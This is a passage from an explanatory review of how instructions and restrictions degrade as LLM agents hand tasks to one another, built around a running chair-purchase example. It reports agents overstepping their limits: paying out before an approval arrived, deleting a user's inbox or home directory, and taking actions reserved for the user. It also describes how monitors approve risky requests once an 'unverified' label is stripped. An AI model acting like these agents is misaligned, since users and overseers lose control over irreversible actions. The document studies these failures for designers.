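These percentages cover only the 164 of 200 chains in which the true name lasted until the third step, since in the others there was nothing to replace. No relay could have corrected the error, because nothing else in the brief identified the real owner. The test shows that a fixed format does not make an agent suspicious of a false but plausible value.

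In the chair order, once "$180 plus delivery" was in a brief, agents would probably pass it on as reliably as "$180 including delivery". An agent might notice the error if the brief also gave a total budget of $7,200 including delivery, because 40 chairs at $180 would leave nothing for delivery. Zeng did not test errors that another fact contradicts.

The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The data rule out an average loss of more than about three points for JSON and triples, but a loss of up to 13 points remains possible for free prose. An owner's name is also a fairly isolated fact, whereas a wrong deadline could lead a later agent to change the delivery method or the list of suppliers, if its job allowed changes.

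### Telling agents to copy accurately

Every agent in Zeng's chains had instructions to reissue the complete brief. Critics of an earlier experiment have argued that instructions like this hide what models do without them. In that experiment, described in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) passed short stories down chains of 15 agents to see whether the agents would distort them as people distort rumours. The prompt asked each agent to pass the story on in its own words "as accurately as possible". An automatic similarity measure classed about 76 percent of GPT-3.5's results as distorted and none of GPT-4's. Human judges classed 45.5 percent of GPT-3.5's results and 9.5 percent of GPT-4's as distorted.

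*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, objects that the accuracy request partly predetermines the result. In its rerun with GPT-3.5, which used 100 chains for each version of the prompt, the stories drifted from the original significantly faster without the request. That drift did not differ significantly from the drift of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but with a p-value of 0.079, this is weak evidence that the two are the same.

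The objection is sound if the aim is to learn how people spread rumours, since people passing on a rumour are not told to be accurate. It is much weaker for agents at work, because a designer can put that instruction into every agent's prompt, and if it reduces drift, that is a reason to use it. *The PIMMUR Principles* itself exempts studies of how a given group of machines behaves, as opposed to studies that use machines as stand-ins for people.

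But the objection limits what we can conclude about systems whose designers have not given the instruction. Zeng told agents to pass on everything even when they wrote in free prose, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent delegates as it sees fit. The instruction also has to reach every agent, and Zeng repeated it at each step. If the firm wrote "pass these conditions on word for word" only in its message to the assistant, the procurement agent might copy the conditions faithfully but leave out that sentence. The brief it wrote for the negotiating agent would then be the last faithful copy. A standing instruction in each agent's system prompt avoids this.

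Copying a short, explicit brief is therefore nearly a solved problem for a strong model, at least on this one test by one author. Most orchestrators have to do more than copy. The procurement agent, for example, has to decide what the negotiating agent needs, leave out what it should not reveal, and turn a purchase request into instructions for bargaining. Zeng attributes the steep losses in other studies to each stage transforming the content, but did not include such a stage for comparison. Srivastava and colleagues' audit fits this explanation, since the orchestrators that left the field name out of their briefs could surely have copied it if asked.

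Designers can use this difference by keeping the two jobs separate. The procurement agent could copy word for word the conditions that apply to the negotiating agent into a separate block, then write its own instructions around that block. The procurement agent would still have to choose the right conditions to copy, and Zeng's experiment provides no evidence on how well agents do this.

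## What a later agent loses when it sees only the previous message

Zeng's agents were told to restate the whole brief, and the strong model did so almost without loss. In many pipelines, however, each agent has a different job, and its message contains what that job produces. Later agents lack any information the message omits unless they can also see the original request. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy by running the same pipelines with and without access to the original request.

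### The decomposition tax

Their main pipeline solves a mathematics problem in four separate calls to the same model. The first call reads the problem and lists the numerical quantities and what has to be found. The second writes down the expressions to compute, the third evaluates them, and the fourth puts the answer in a fixed format.

In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the other version, Bu and colleagues re-ground every later stage, which means that it also sees the original problem. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

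tax = accuracy with re-grounding − accuracy without re-grounding

A large tax means the later stages needed something that was missing from the messages. A pipeline can have a small tax and still work badly if both versions are equally bad.

The experiment tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two benchmarks. GSM-Hard contains school word problems with awkward numbers, and MATH-500 contains harder, competition-style problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by the model with the largest tax and by the three newest models.

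| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Tax (points) | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Across the 118 main comparisons, the tax averaged 15.2 points in pipelines with a condensing instruction and 3.9 points in pipelines that told the first stage to restate the problem. Still, in the four-stage pipeline, 17 of the 20 models tested on MATH-500 had a tax distinguishable from zero, as did 16 of the 20 tested on GSM-Hard. The tax averaged 23.2 points for the three newest models and 33.8 points for three older ones.

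The last column helps in deciding whether to split a task at all. Where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, re-grounding closed a median of 63 percent of the gap. Even with every stage re-grounded, the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. For these mathematics problems, then, the best repair is to use a single call. The firm buying chairs may not have that option, for example if the negotiating agent belongs to another company.

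Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length might help a model regardless of content. Bu and colleagues checked this on three models with a placebo that kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced all but at most one of its words with blanks. The placebo added at least 60 percent as many tokens as the real problem, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. This is good evidence that the stages needed the content, although the placebo was run only on GSM-Hard and the largest taxes were on MATH-500. Nobody tested whether the strict pipeline could make up the difference by using the same number of extra tokens for more reasoning.

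### How one instruction sets the loss

Bu and colleagues then rewrote a single stage's instruction in a three-stage pipeline. One version asked for the numerical quantities and exactly what the problem asks. The other asked for the same things plus "every relationship stated between them". They tried each version with the output as a list and as prose, and left the other stages alone. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

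| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, the question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Adding one clause cut the loss from 36.5 to 7.0 points for a stage that writes a list. The clause reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

A list could leave out how quantities are related. Suppose a problem says that a pen costs $3 and a notebook costs $2 more than a pen. A stage that lists the quantities might write "pen: $3; notebook: $2; find the cost of a notebook". The list includes both numbers but omits "more than a pen", so the next stage will probably answer $2. It is harder to write a sentence with both numbers without saying how they are related, which may be why prose lost less even without the clause.

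Part of the effect comes from the wording of the instructions. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from all the instructions, the tax for the condensed list fell by between 11.5 and 35 points on the seven models that had shown a tax. Perhaps the models had taken "numerical quantities" too literally in problems that depend on more than numbers. In the four-stage pipeline, however, the tax remained on four of five models after the same rewording.

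The same problem can arise with the chair order. If the procurement agent's instructions tell it to extract the key parameters, it might write: "Quantity: 40. Material: not leather. Maximum price: $180. Delivery: 14 March." A search for "$180" or "delivery" would find a match, but the list no longer says that the maximum price includes delivery. A seller offers chairs at $175 plus $12 each for delivery. The negotiating agent compares $175 with $180 and accepts, and the firm pays $7,480, $280 over its limit. A list can avoid this by keeping related details in one entry, as in "Maximum price per chair, including delivery: $180".

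### Why a stronger model cannot restore what is missing

A better negotiating agent would not reliably solve the problem, for a reason that information theory calls the data-processing inequality. In words, processing a message cannot add information about something that the message leaves open. In symbols, let Y be the fact that the last agent needs, M₀ the original request and M₁ the message that another agent wrote from it. If the last agent can learn about Y only through M₁, the three form a chain Y → M₀ → M₁, and

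I(Y; M₁) ≤ I(Y; M₀)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose the firm was equally likely to have meant a price that includes delivery or one that excludes it. Anyone who reads the firm's message can tell which it meant, so the message carries one bit about Y. The procurement agent's list would be the same in both cases, so it carries none. An agent that has only the list will be right half the time on average, however capable it is.

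Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a version of this for whole networks of agents. If nobody in the network gets new outside information, the network cannot do better than one ideal decision-maker who sees all the original evidence. For a chain of L handoffs scored by logarithmic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, they show that the total loss is a sum with one term per handoff:

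total loss = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

Each term is the information about Y that one message contains and the next lacks. No term can be negative, so a later handoff cannot recover information that an earlier one lost.

All this assumes that the agent has no other source. It could get information from outside the chain by looking the answer up, asking the principal or seeing the original request. It might also know that buyers usually quote prices with delivery included. Its guess would then be more likely right than wrong, but it still wouldn't know whether this firm does the same.

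The inequality also describes ideal readers, and real models can fail to use the information they have. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) accepts the inequality but adds that a model that uses a long context badly can do worse than a well-designed pipeline. More reasoning can help a model use information it has received. In an experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), a model given a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form answered 22 of 25 questions about it correctly, and all 25 when it was allowed more reasoning.

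In another of their tests, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew a product's specifications. When each agent reported only its estimate of the probability that the product matched the order, a program that combined the estimates was right in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents forwarded the specifications, a model got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities given what they knew, so their errors came entirely from the choice of what to send. Reports going back up the chain can have the same defect. If the negotiating agent writes that an offer is "probably acceptable", the procurement agent can't check the offer against the firm's conditions, whereas "$175 plus $12 delivery" would let it see the problem.

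### A fall from 90.7 to 22.5 percent

Ao and colleagues also found much larger losses than the decomposition tax in an experiment from the March 2026 version of their paper. A later version has different experiments. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model got 90.7 percent right when it saw the question directly. In chains where later stages saw only the previous message, accuracy was 41.2 percent with two stages, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

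These figures are accurate but easy to misread. The first agent was instructed to analyse what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, in two or three paragraphs, without answering. It was not instructed to repeat the question or the four options. In the three-stage chain, the second agent had to reason about the options from that analysis, and the third had to pick a letter from the second agent's reasoning. If the analysis omitted option C's content, the later agents had no good reason to choose C.

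So the experiment shows how badly a chain can do when its first message omits the task, but it is weak evidence of how much is lost at an ordinary handoff. The losses also don't grow steadily with the number of stages, since three stages did slightly better than two. Ao and colleagues do not print separate prompts for the five-stage chain, so its fall to roughly chance level is hard to explain.

They also tried a three-stage chain that passed on a probability for each of the four options instead of prose. On 50 of the questions it scored 75.2 percent, against 58.1 percent for prose. They attribute the gain to the more structured format. But the first agent in this version estimated how likely each answer was, while the first agent in the prose version was forbidden to answer, so the two chains differed in more than format.

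### Which agent should see the original again

If cost or privacy allows only one later agent to see the original, results from Bu and colleagues favor the agent right after the handoff that loses information, even if it isn't the earliest. They tested a pipeline whose first handoff restated the problem fully and whose second condensed it to a list. On all seven models and both benchmarks, showing the original to the stage after the condensed list worked better than showing it to the stage before. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to every stage gained 25.0 points, showing it only to the stage after the list gained 23.5, and showing it only to the stage before the list lost 2.5.

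The stage before the loss already had a full restatement, so the original gave it little new information. It was also still instructed to write a condensed list, which was likely to omit whatever it had learned from the original. This explains why the early repair did not help, but not why it lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points, and on GSM-Hard for three of the seven. Bu and colleagues give no mechanism for these drops.

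They wanted a rule that would identify the vulnerable stage from the prompts alone. They predicted that a condensed message would hurt a stage told to output only the expressions to compute, but not a stage free to reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they fixed their predictions and how they would judge them. In one pipeline, both kinds of stage received the same kind of condensed list, and the result was the reverse of the prediction on all four models. With Gemma-3-12B, re-grounding gained 46.0 points for the stage that was free to reason and 9.0 for the restricted stage. Of the four predictions that distinguished their rule from a simpler one, three failed and the fourth could not be scored, so they consider the rule refuted.

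One possible reason is that the stage doing most of the reasoning needs the most information. But in that pipeline, the stage that did most of the reasoning also had the freedom to reason, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For now, to find out which agent needs the original, a designer has to give it to one agent at a time and measure the difference.

Re-grounding can also help with errors introduced upstream. Zeng's relays passed on a wrong name because they had nothing to compare it with. In a companion paper, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output on 120 GSM-Hard problems. Qwen3-14B then solved about 21 percent of them. Accuracy rose to about 53 percent when the second stage could see the original problem and to 60 percent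 when the third could too. Re-grounding the last stage added nothing. Passing on the outputs of all the earlier stages instead of the problem also passed on the error. On this model, adding an inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers, while an inspector that could see it scored 60.8 points higher.

In the chair order, the procurement agent's brief omits the word "including". Showing the procurement agent the firm's message a second time would do little if it were still instructed to list key parameters. The negotiating agent needs to see the firm's original message. If the firm withholds the ceiling from that agent, whichever agent approves the offers needs to see the message instead.

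Passing on an excerpt of the original request would be a compromise, but the excerpt has to be well chosen. When Bu and colleagues left half of the problem's words visible, the three models they tested recovered almost none of the full gain. With three quarters visible, the models recovered between 15 and 40 percent of it. Blanking out words is cruder than leaving out whole conditions that don't concern the agent, so a careful excerpt would probably do better, but half of a request may still be less than half as useful as all of it.

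### Outside mathematics

The size of the tax may be different for other kinds of work. Bu and colleagues managed a clean comparison on only one non-mathematical task, a letter puzzle called LastLetter. The tax was smaller there in all four comparisons, which covered two models, though the researchers call this a direction and not a result. In one pipeline, the tax for Qwen2.5-7B was 7.5 points on LastLetter and 27.0 on MATH-500.

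Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank's compliance checks with a pipeline in which one agent interviews the customer, a second does research and a third decides. The second and third agents see only the previous agent's summary. In one type of case, the customer has the same name as a politician on a watch list but a different date of birth and nationality. If the summary leaves out these differences, the deciding agent may escalate a case that it should have approved. In another type, a summary that omits a hidden owner leads the agent to approve a case that it should have escalated.

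When facts had to pass through two handoffs, Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of the 16 relevant facts its agents had discovered, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30. When an orchestrator delegated to subagents instead, Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of 26 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18. A single agent, with no handoffs, lost none. The samples are small, and the test searched each summary for set terms, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses. The models handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, which is too few to show how much the lost facts changed the final decisions.

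The gap between the two models suggests that a frontier model would lose less than the small models did in the mathematics experiments. Those experiments do not show how much frontier agents would lose when they negotiate and buy.

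## How a requirement turns into a suggestion

Most of the losses described so far were of content, such as a field name or the word "including". A requirement can also keep its content but no longer read as binding, as when the rule about deposits became something the client "would like to hear about". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what receiving agents do with restrictions weakened in this way.

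### An approval that became a formality

Each test has three stages. A reviewer reads the whole case, including the company's policy, and finds an obstacle such as a missing approval. A second model call writes the handoff, containing a text, a recommended action and some status fields. An executor then chooses from a fixed list of actions. It receives the handoff, the goal and any notes about deadlines, but not the full policy or the approval record. Nobody grants the approval in the meantime, so any action the policy forbade at the start is still forbidden at the end. The reviewer found the obstacle in every test, so later mistakes can't be due to the reviewer missing it.

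In the paper's main example, a company wants to share a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. External sharing requires a security review, but the approval is missing. The reviewer marks this as a blocker and suggests requesting approval. In the handoff, the approval becomes "a formality that will be completed after" and is not supposed to hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

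The handoff still mentions the approval, so retention is intact, but binding force has gone and the executor fails to comply.

An agent can also treat an approval as a formality even when there is no handoff. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a manager approved the release of $43,650, and a Gemini agent then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It requested approval for the larger sum, saw that the request was still pending and transferred the money about three minutes before the manager approved it. That agent broke a rule that applied to it directly, whereas the executor in the vendor example had only a text in which another model had already explained the rule away.

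### The four parts of a restriction

Sun and colleagues break a restriction down into four parts:

- The stop status is the fact that the action is blocked for now.
- The prerequisite is what has to happen before the action is allowed.
- The responsible authority is whoever can make that happen.
- The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime.

A full version of the deposit rule might read: "Do not pay a deposit yet. The office manager has to approve it first. Until then, ask the seller to hold the price without one." The firm's own wording, that the assistant must ask before paying any deposit, leaves out what to do while waiting for an answer.

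The study measures the handoff text and the executor's behaviour separately. A handoff counts as deactivated if it no longer makes the blocked action depend on the prerequisite and shows some sign of weakening, such as presenting the restriction as a caveat, leaving it for a later check or omitting the fallback. A forbidden action is one that the executor chooses even though the original case rules it out. Deactivation includes plain omissions, so a high rate does not mean that the wording was softened in every case.

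### Five ways to weaken a restriction

The model that wrote the handoff worked under conditions designed to produce one of five changes:

- Compression shortens the review, which can drop some of the four parts or reduce a stop to a caveat.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline first, so that the restriction looks like an adjustment to work already under way.
- Convergence repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low.
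- Ownership deferral leaves the approval to somebody downstream, as in "whoever makes the payment can check whether the deposit needs sign-off".
- Precedent substitution cites an earlier case, such as a deposit that the firm approved last year, in place of a current approval.

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes, divided among 14 conditions and six model configurations. The table gives the percentages for seven of the conditions.

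| Handoff | Restriction deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer of the restriction | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Compression that keeps the set fields | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Convergence, with repeated low-risk framing | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Multi-step compression | 97.2 | 31.9 |

Direct transfer copies the restriction into the handoff, so its zeros are a baseline and don't measure how well agents brief each other. The low figures for compression with fixed fields fit Zeng's finding that JSON messages stayed fairly stable once the first agent had filled them in.

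The framing probably matters more than the choice of verb. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences about everyday situations expressed an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes for 2 percent of the original sentences and for 98 percent after the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". The difference between those two words was small, with "must" producing a yes 86 percent of the time and "should" 79 percent, averaged over the models. These models were labelling sentences and did not have to act on them. Models also don't seem to habitually write "should" for "must", since *The Deontic Gap* (2026) finds that AI-written text favours "must" and "need to" and uses "should" and "have to" less than human writing does.

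### Why more damage does not always mean more harm

Multi-step compression deactivated more restrictions than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One likely reason is that an incomplete handoff can still contain something that stops the executor, while ownership deferral gives the executor a reason to go ahead. Multi-step compression lost the stop status in 86 percent of handoffs and the responsible authority in 89 percent, but it lost the fallback in only 54 percent. An executor that reads "request approval" as the next step can avoid the forbidden action without knowing why it is forbidden.

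A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues started with cases where weakened handoffs led to forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time, then added back one part of the restriction at a time. Adding only the stop status cut forbidden action to zero, although 73.4 percent of the handoffs still counted as deactivated. Adding only the prerequisite left forbidden action at 73.4 percent, so executors often went ahead even when the handoff named the missing approval.

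The ranking in the table also depends on how the handoffs were written. In a separate comparison of compression methods, a light summary deactivated 25 percent of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff deactivated all of them and led to forbidden action in 54.2 percent of episodes. A three-step version that also stressed agreement on delivery raised this to 83.3 percent, compared with 31.9 percent in the main experiment. Once the deactivation rate reaches 100 percent, it can't show which handoffs lead to more forbidden actions.

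The model matters at least as much as the wording. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, although 22.7 percent of its handoffs were deactivated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took one in 43.1 percent of episodes without extended reasoning and in 58.3 percent with it. These two DeepSeek configurations account for about four fifths of the forbidden actions. Without them, the overall rate after a weakened handoff would fall from about 28 percent to about 8 percent, assuming every configuration ran each condition equally often. A firm therefore has little reason to expect a figure near 60.8 percent from any given model.

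### Repairing the text or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues tested each remedy on the same 64 damaged handoffs with two executor set-ups, for a total of 128 runs per remedy. In some runs, they inserted the missing parts of the restriction into the handoff. In others, they left the handoff alone and either changed the executor's instructions or gave the executor permission information.

| Remedy | Executor recognised the blocker (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
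|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 85.2 |
| Restore all four parts | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Restore all but the stop status | 40.6 | 7.0 |
| Mild instruction to check authorisation | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Strict instruction to check authorisation | 85.9 | 0.0 |
| Result of a simulated permission lookup | 82.8 | 0.0 |

The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so the executor no longer had to work out what to do. This change does not explain the whole improvement, because forbidden actions also fell to zero when the researchers restored everything except the fallback and left the old recommendation in place.

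The checks prevented nearly all the harm, but 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still deactivated. In the chair order, the negotiating agent might check, find no approval and refuse to pay the deposit. If the brief stays in the files and still describes the approval as a formality, a payment agent that reads it the next day without an instruction to check could pay. This is an inference, since the study did not pass the damaged handoffs to further readers.

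The text of the original restriction can be restored only if somebody still has it. The researchers did, but an orchestrator that has compacted its history might not. Every case in the study also had an unresolved obstacle, so an executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore do not show whether a strict check would also block deposits that the firm had approved.

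### How much the set-up builds in

The executor's standard instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative, take the fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. So when a model turned the blocker into a caveat, the executor followed its instructions by going ahead. The study therefore shows what happens when a deferential executor receives a weakened handoff. The authorisation checks confirm that a more suspicious executor would have done better.

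The handoffs were also partly scripted to leave an approval to somebody downstream, so 76.7 percent is not an estimate of how often agents do this unprompted. The cases were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. In the multi-step conditions, a single model call simulated the whole chain of agents. Sun and colleagues did rebuild five of the conditions in AutoGen and LangGraph, two frameworks for running several agents. Ownership deferral led to forbidden action in 75 percent of episodes in one framework and 62.5 percent in the other, but each figure comes from only eight episodes.

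The measurement of the handoff text seems sound. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how each had been produced. They marked the restriction as deactivated in 1.6 percent of the handoffs meant to preserve it and in 90.5 percent of the rest. But they often disagreed with the study's automatic checker about whether a handoff still named the responsible authority, so the figures for that part are less reliable.

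### Handoffs that nobody scripted

In *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own handoffs while working on 600 office tasks. Each task includes work the user wants done and actions that need the user's approval first, and the agents have the tools for both. In one task, the agents check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but they may not issue any payment until the user approves.

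Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7 percent, and hierarchies of supervisors and workers in 11.7 percent. In the hierarchies, the rate rose from 2.7 percent with one layer of supervisors to 19.8 percent with three. The number of layers may not be the only cause, because the hierarchies also completed the required work in more tasks (97.1 percent against about 86 percent), and the deeper ones made more handoffs and had more exposure to tool calls.

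A judge model also recorded whether the constraint had been weakened or lost before it reached the agent that acted. More than seven in ten losses occurred at the first handoff. For some models, though, lost constraints explain few of the violations. In three-layer hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5 percent of tasks, but the judge found a lost constraint in only 1.3 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0 and 1.0 percent. The judge caught 83 percent of the losses that people identified in a validation sample, so missed losses are unlikely to explain the difference. These agents mostly seem to have violated constraints that their briefs still stated as requirements.

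GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, lost or weakened the constraint in 44.7 percent of multi-agent runs but took a reserved action in at most 1.5 percent under any arrangement. When Sol led a hierarchy of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the workers took reserved actions in 24.9 percent of tasks, compared with about 9 percent for hierarchies made up entirely of Nano. Because the workers were the same in both cases, this is fairly good evidence that Sol's briefs caused many of the violations. Firms that try to save money by having a frontier model direct cheap subagents risk the same problem.

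Xu and colleagues compare this with a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. They report that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system. That doesn't establish that a brief had left out the one-directory limit.

### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

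A handoff can also make a statement stronger. Suppose the seller tells the negotiating agent that the firm has already agreed to a deposit. The agent reports "deposit authorised, according to the seller, not confirmed", and a summary shortens this to "deposit authorised". *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how such a change affects monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an action before it happens.

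Hu wrote 40 risky requests that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as approving a $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order or booking a venue deposit before a quoted price expires that night. In one version, the request came with a note that a planning agent asserts the action is authorised, labelled "UNVERIFIED". In another, the note read only "this action is authorized". Removing the label and the attribution raised approval from 5 to 60 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Most models approved requests about as often with the bare claim as with one marked "VERIFIED". Mistral-7B approved all the risky requests in both versions.

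Ordinary rewriting often removed the label. Five models that summarised a message lost the unverified status in 10 to 13 percent of the summaries that Hu audited. Models that compressed a message for storage in an agent's memory lost it in 36 to 90 percent. When Hu chained a summariser and a memory compressor, the three monitors approved 57 to 81 percent of risky requests, compared with at most 5 percent when they saw the label. All these models were small. The label was also a crude safeguard, because Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 harmless requests when the label was present.

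A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98 percent of notes, up from 59 percent, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48 percent of risky requests. Typical summaries made the authorisation the main statement and moved the caveat to the end: "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The vendor example is similar, because the missing approval was also still in the text.

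A set format did not reliably help either. Hu put the status into a JSON field and had two models summarise the result. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status about 85 percent of the time in JSON, compared with 20 to 25 percent in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it only 10 percent of the time in JSON, though it always did so in prose. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect for two models, but it made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many legitimate, verified requests.

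*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines this problem in general terms: a poorly supported claim passes through a tool or another model and is then treated as well supported, although nobody has added any evidence. This problem limits what an authorisation check can do. The checks in Sun and colleagues' study worked well on handoffs that played down a missing approval. But if a handoff contains a false statement that the approval exists, an agent that checks only the handoff will probably let the payment through, so the agent has to look at the approval record.

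### Constraint drift

Li and colleagues count widened permissions, as well as softened requirements, as constraint drift. In their account, a constraint has operational force only if it is available when the agent acts, attached to the authority under which the agent acts, and stated so that somebody can check the action against it. It must also be possible to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action. On this view, the deposit rule can fail even if every brief repeats it, for instance because the payment agent has permission to pay anything under $2,000 and nothing connects the rule to that permission.

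They conclude that a system should keep its most important constraints as a separate record, with a scope, a version and an expiry date, and check critical actions against that record instead of relying on what an agent remembers. Only constraints that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need this form, they argue, and the others can stay in ordinary language or go to a person. That allows for vague instructions such as "Be careful with this data", which can't be turned into a yes-or-no test. The deposit rule and the price ceiling would easily qualify for the record, but a wish for "reasonably comfortable" chairs would not.

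Their own test supports only part of the proposal. When they replayed the AgentLeak runs with a filter on every message and memory entry, the share of runs with an internal leak fell from more than two thirds to 4.6 percent. But they applied the filter to recordings of finished runs, so no agent had to work without the information it removed, and the test did not cover delegation.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of keeping such a record during delegation. In the first, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a policy for each tool, and a monitor checks every call against it. This reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations but did not eliminate them, and it blocked at most 3.5 percent of the calls the task required. In the second, each agent passes the policy to the next and may narrow it but not widen it. This prevented every reserved action, but the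 agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5 percent of required calls, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points.

This is a reason to check against the principal's own words rather than hand permissions down the chain, whether the checking is done by a model or, as with signed payment mandates, by ordinary software. The policy in the first version still came from a model's reading of the request. If that model took "ask before paying any deposit" to mean only large deposits, every later check would repeat the mistake.

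## User instructions dropped when a conversation is summarised

A long session can trigger compaction without the user noticing. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and had then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. Business Insider covered the post the same day and described her as an alignment director at Meta AI.

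The account is Yue's own, and the explanation that the deletions began after her large inbox triggered compaction rests on the same reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Lost in Context Compaction* and write that this "reportedly" happened. They present no logs from her session, but they tested whether compaction could produce such a failure.

### Reconstructing the deletion

Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked it to suggest what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". Nothing in the software blocked a deletion. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised its work using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. It then continued from the summary after a message such as "Keep going."

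The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each with five different phrases, for 100 continuations. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. One summary had changed the job from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and the agent deleted ten emails.

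When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, deletions fell to 13 of 100. The summaries and the inbox were the same, so this is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. In the remaining 13 cases, the agent had the instruction but didn't follow it. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The zero rate before compaction is weaker evidence than 100 continuations would suggest, because they share only 20 histories, and 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The agent also hadn't finished reading the inbox at that point, so it may have had less reason to delete anything. Continuing some runs with the full history would have given a better comparison.

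### A larger test with inserted constraints

The same researchers then measured how often summaries keep what they call side constraints, which are constraints from the user that stay in force for later turns. They wrote 15 of these, three of each kind:

- Action constraints limit what the agent may do, such as showing a command and waiting for approval before running it.
- Information constraints limit what it may disclose, such as the user's name.
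- Process constraints govern how it works, such as searching the web before every answer.
- Preference constraints choose between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units.
- Output constraints govern the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

In the chair order, the approval of deposits is an action constraint and the secrecy of the ceiling is an information constraint.

Wang and colleagues used histories from 50 chats with ChatGPT, 50 runs of a tool-using agent, and 50 long research runs. They inserted each constraint once into each history, in the first user message. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens, while those for GPT-5.4-mini had 220,000. After compaction, a judge model checked whether the summary still stated the constraint. In a blind check of 50 summaries, the judge agreed with a human reader on all of them.

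On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived. The table gives the percentages for five of the eight set-ups.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
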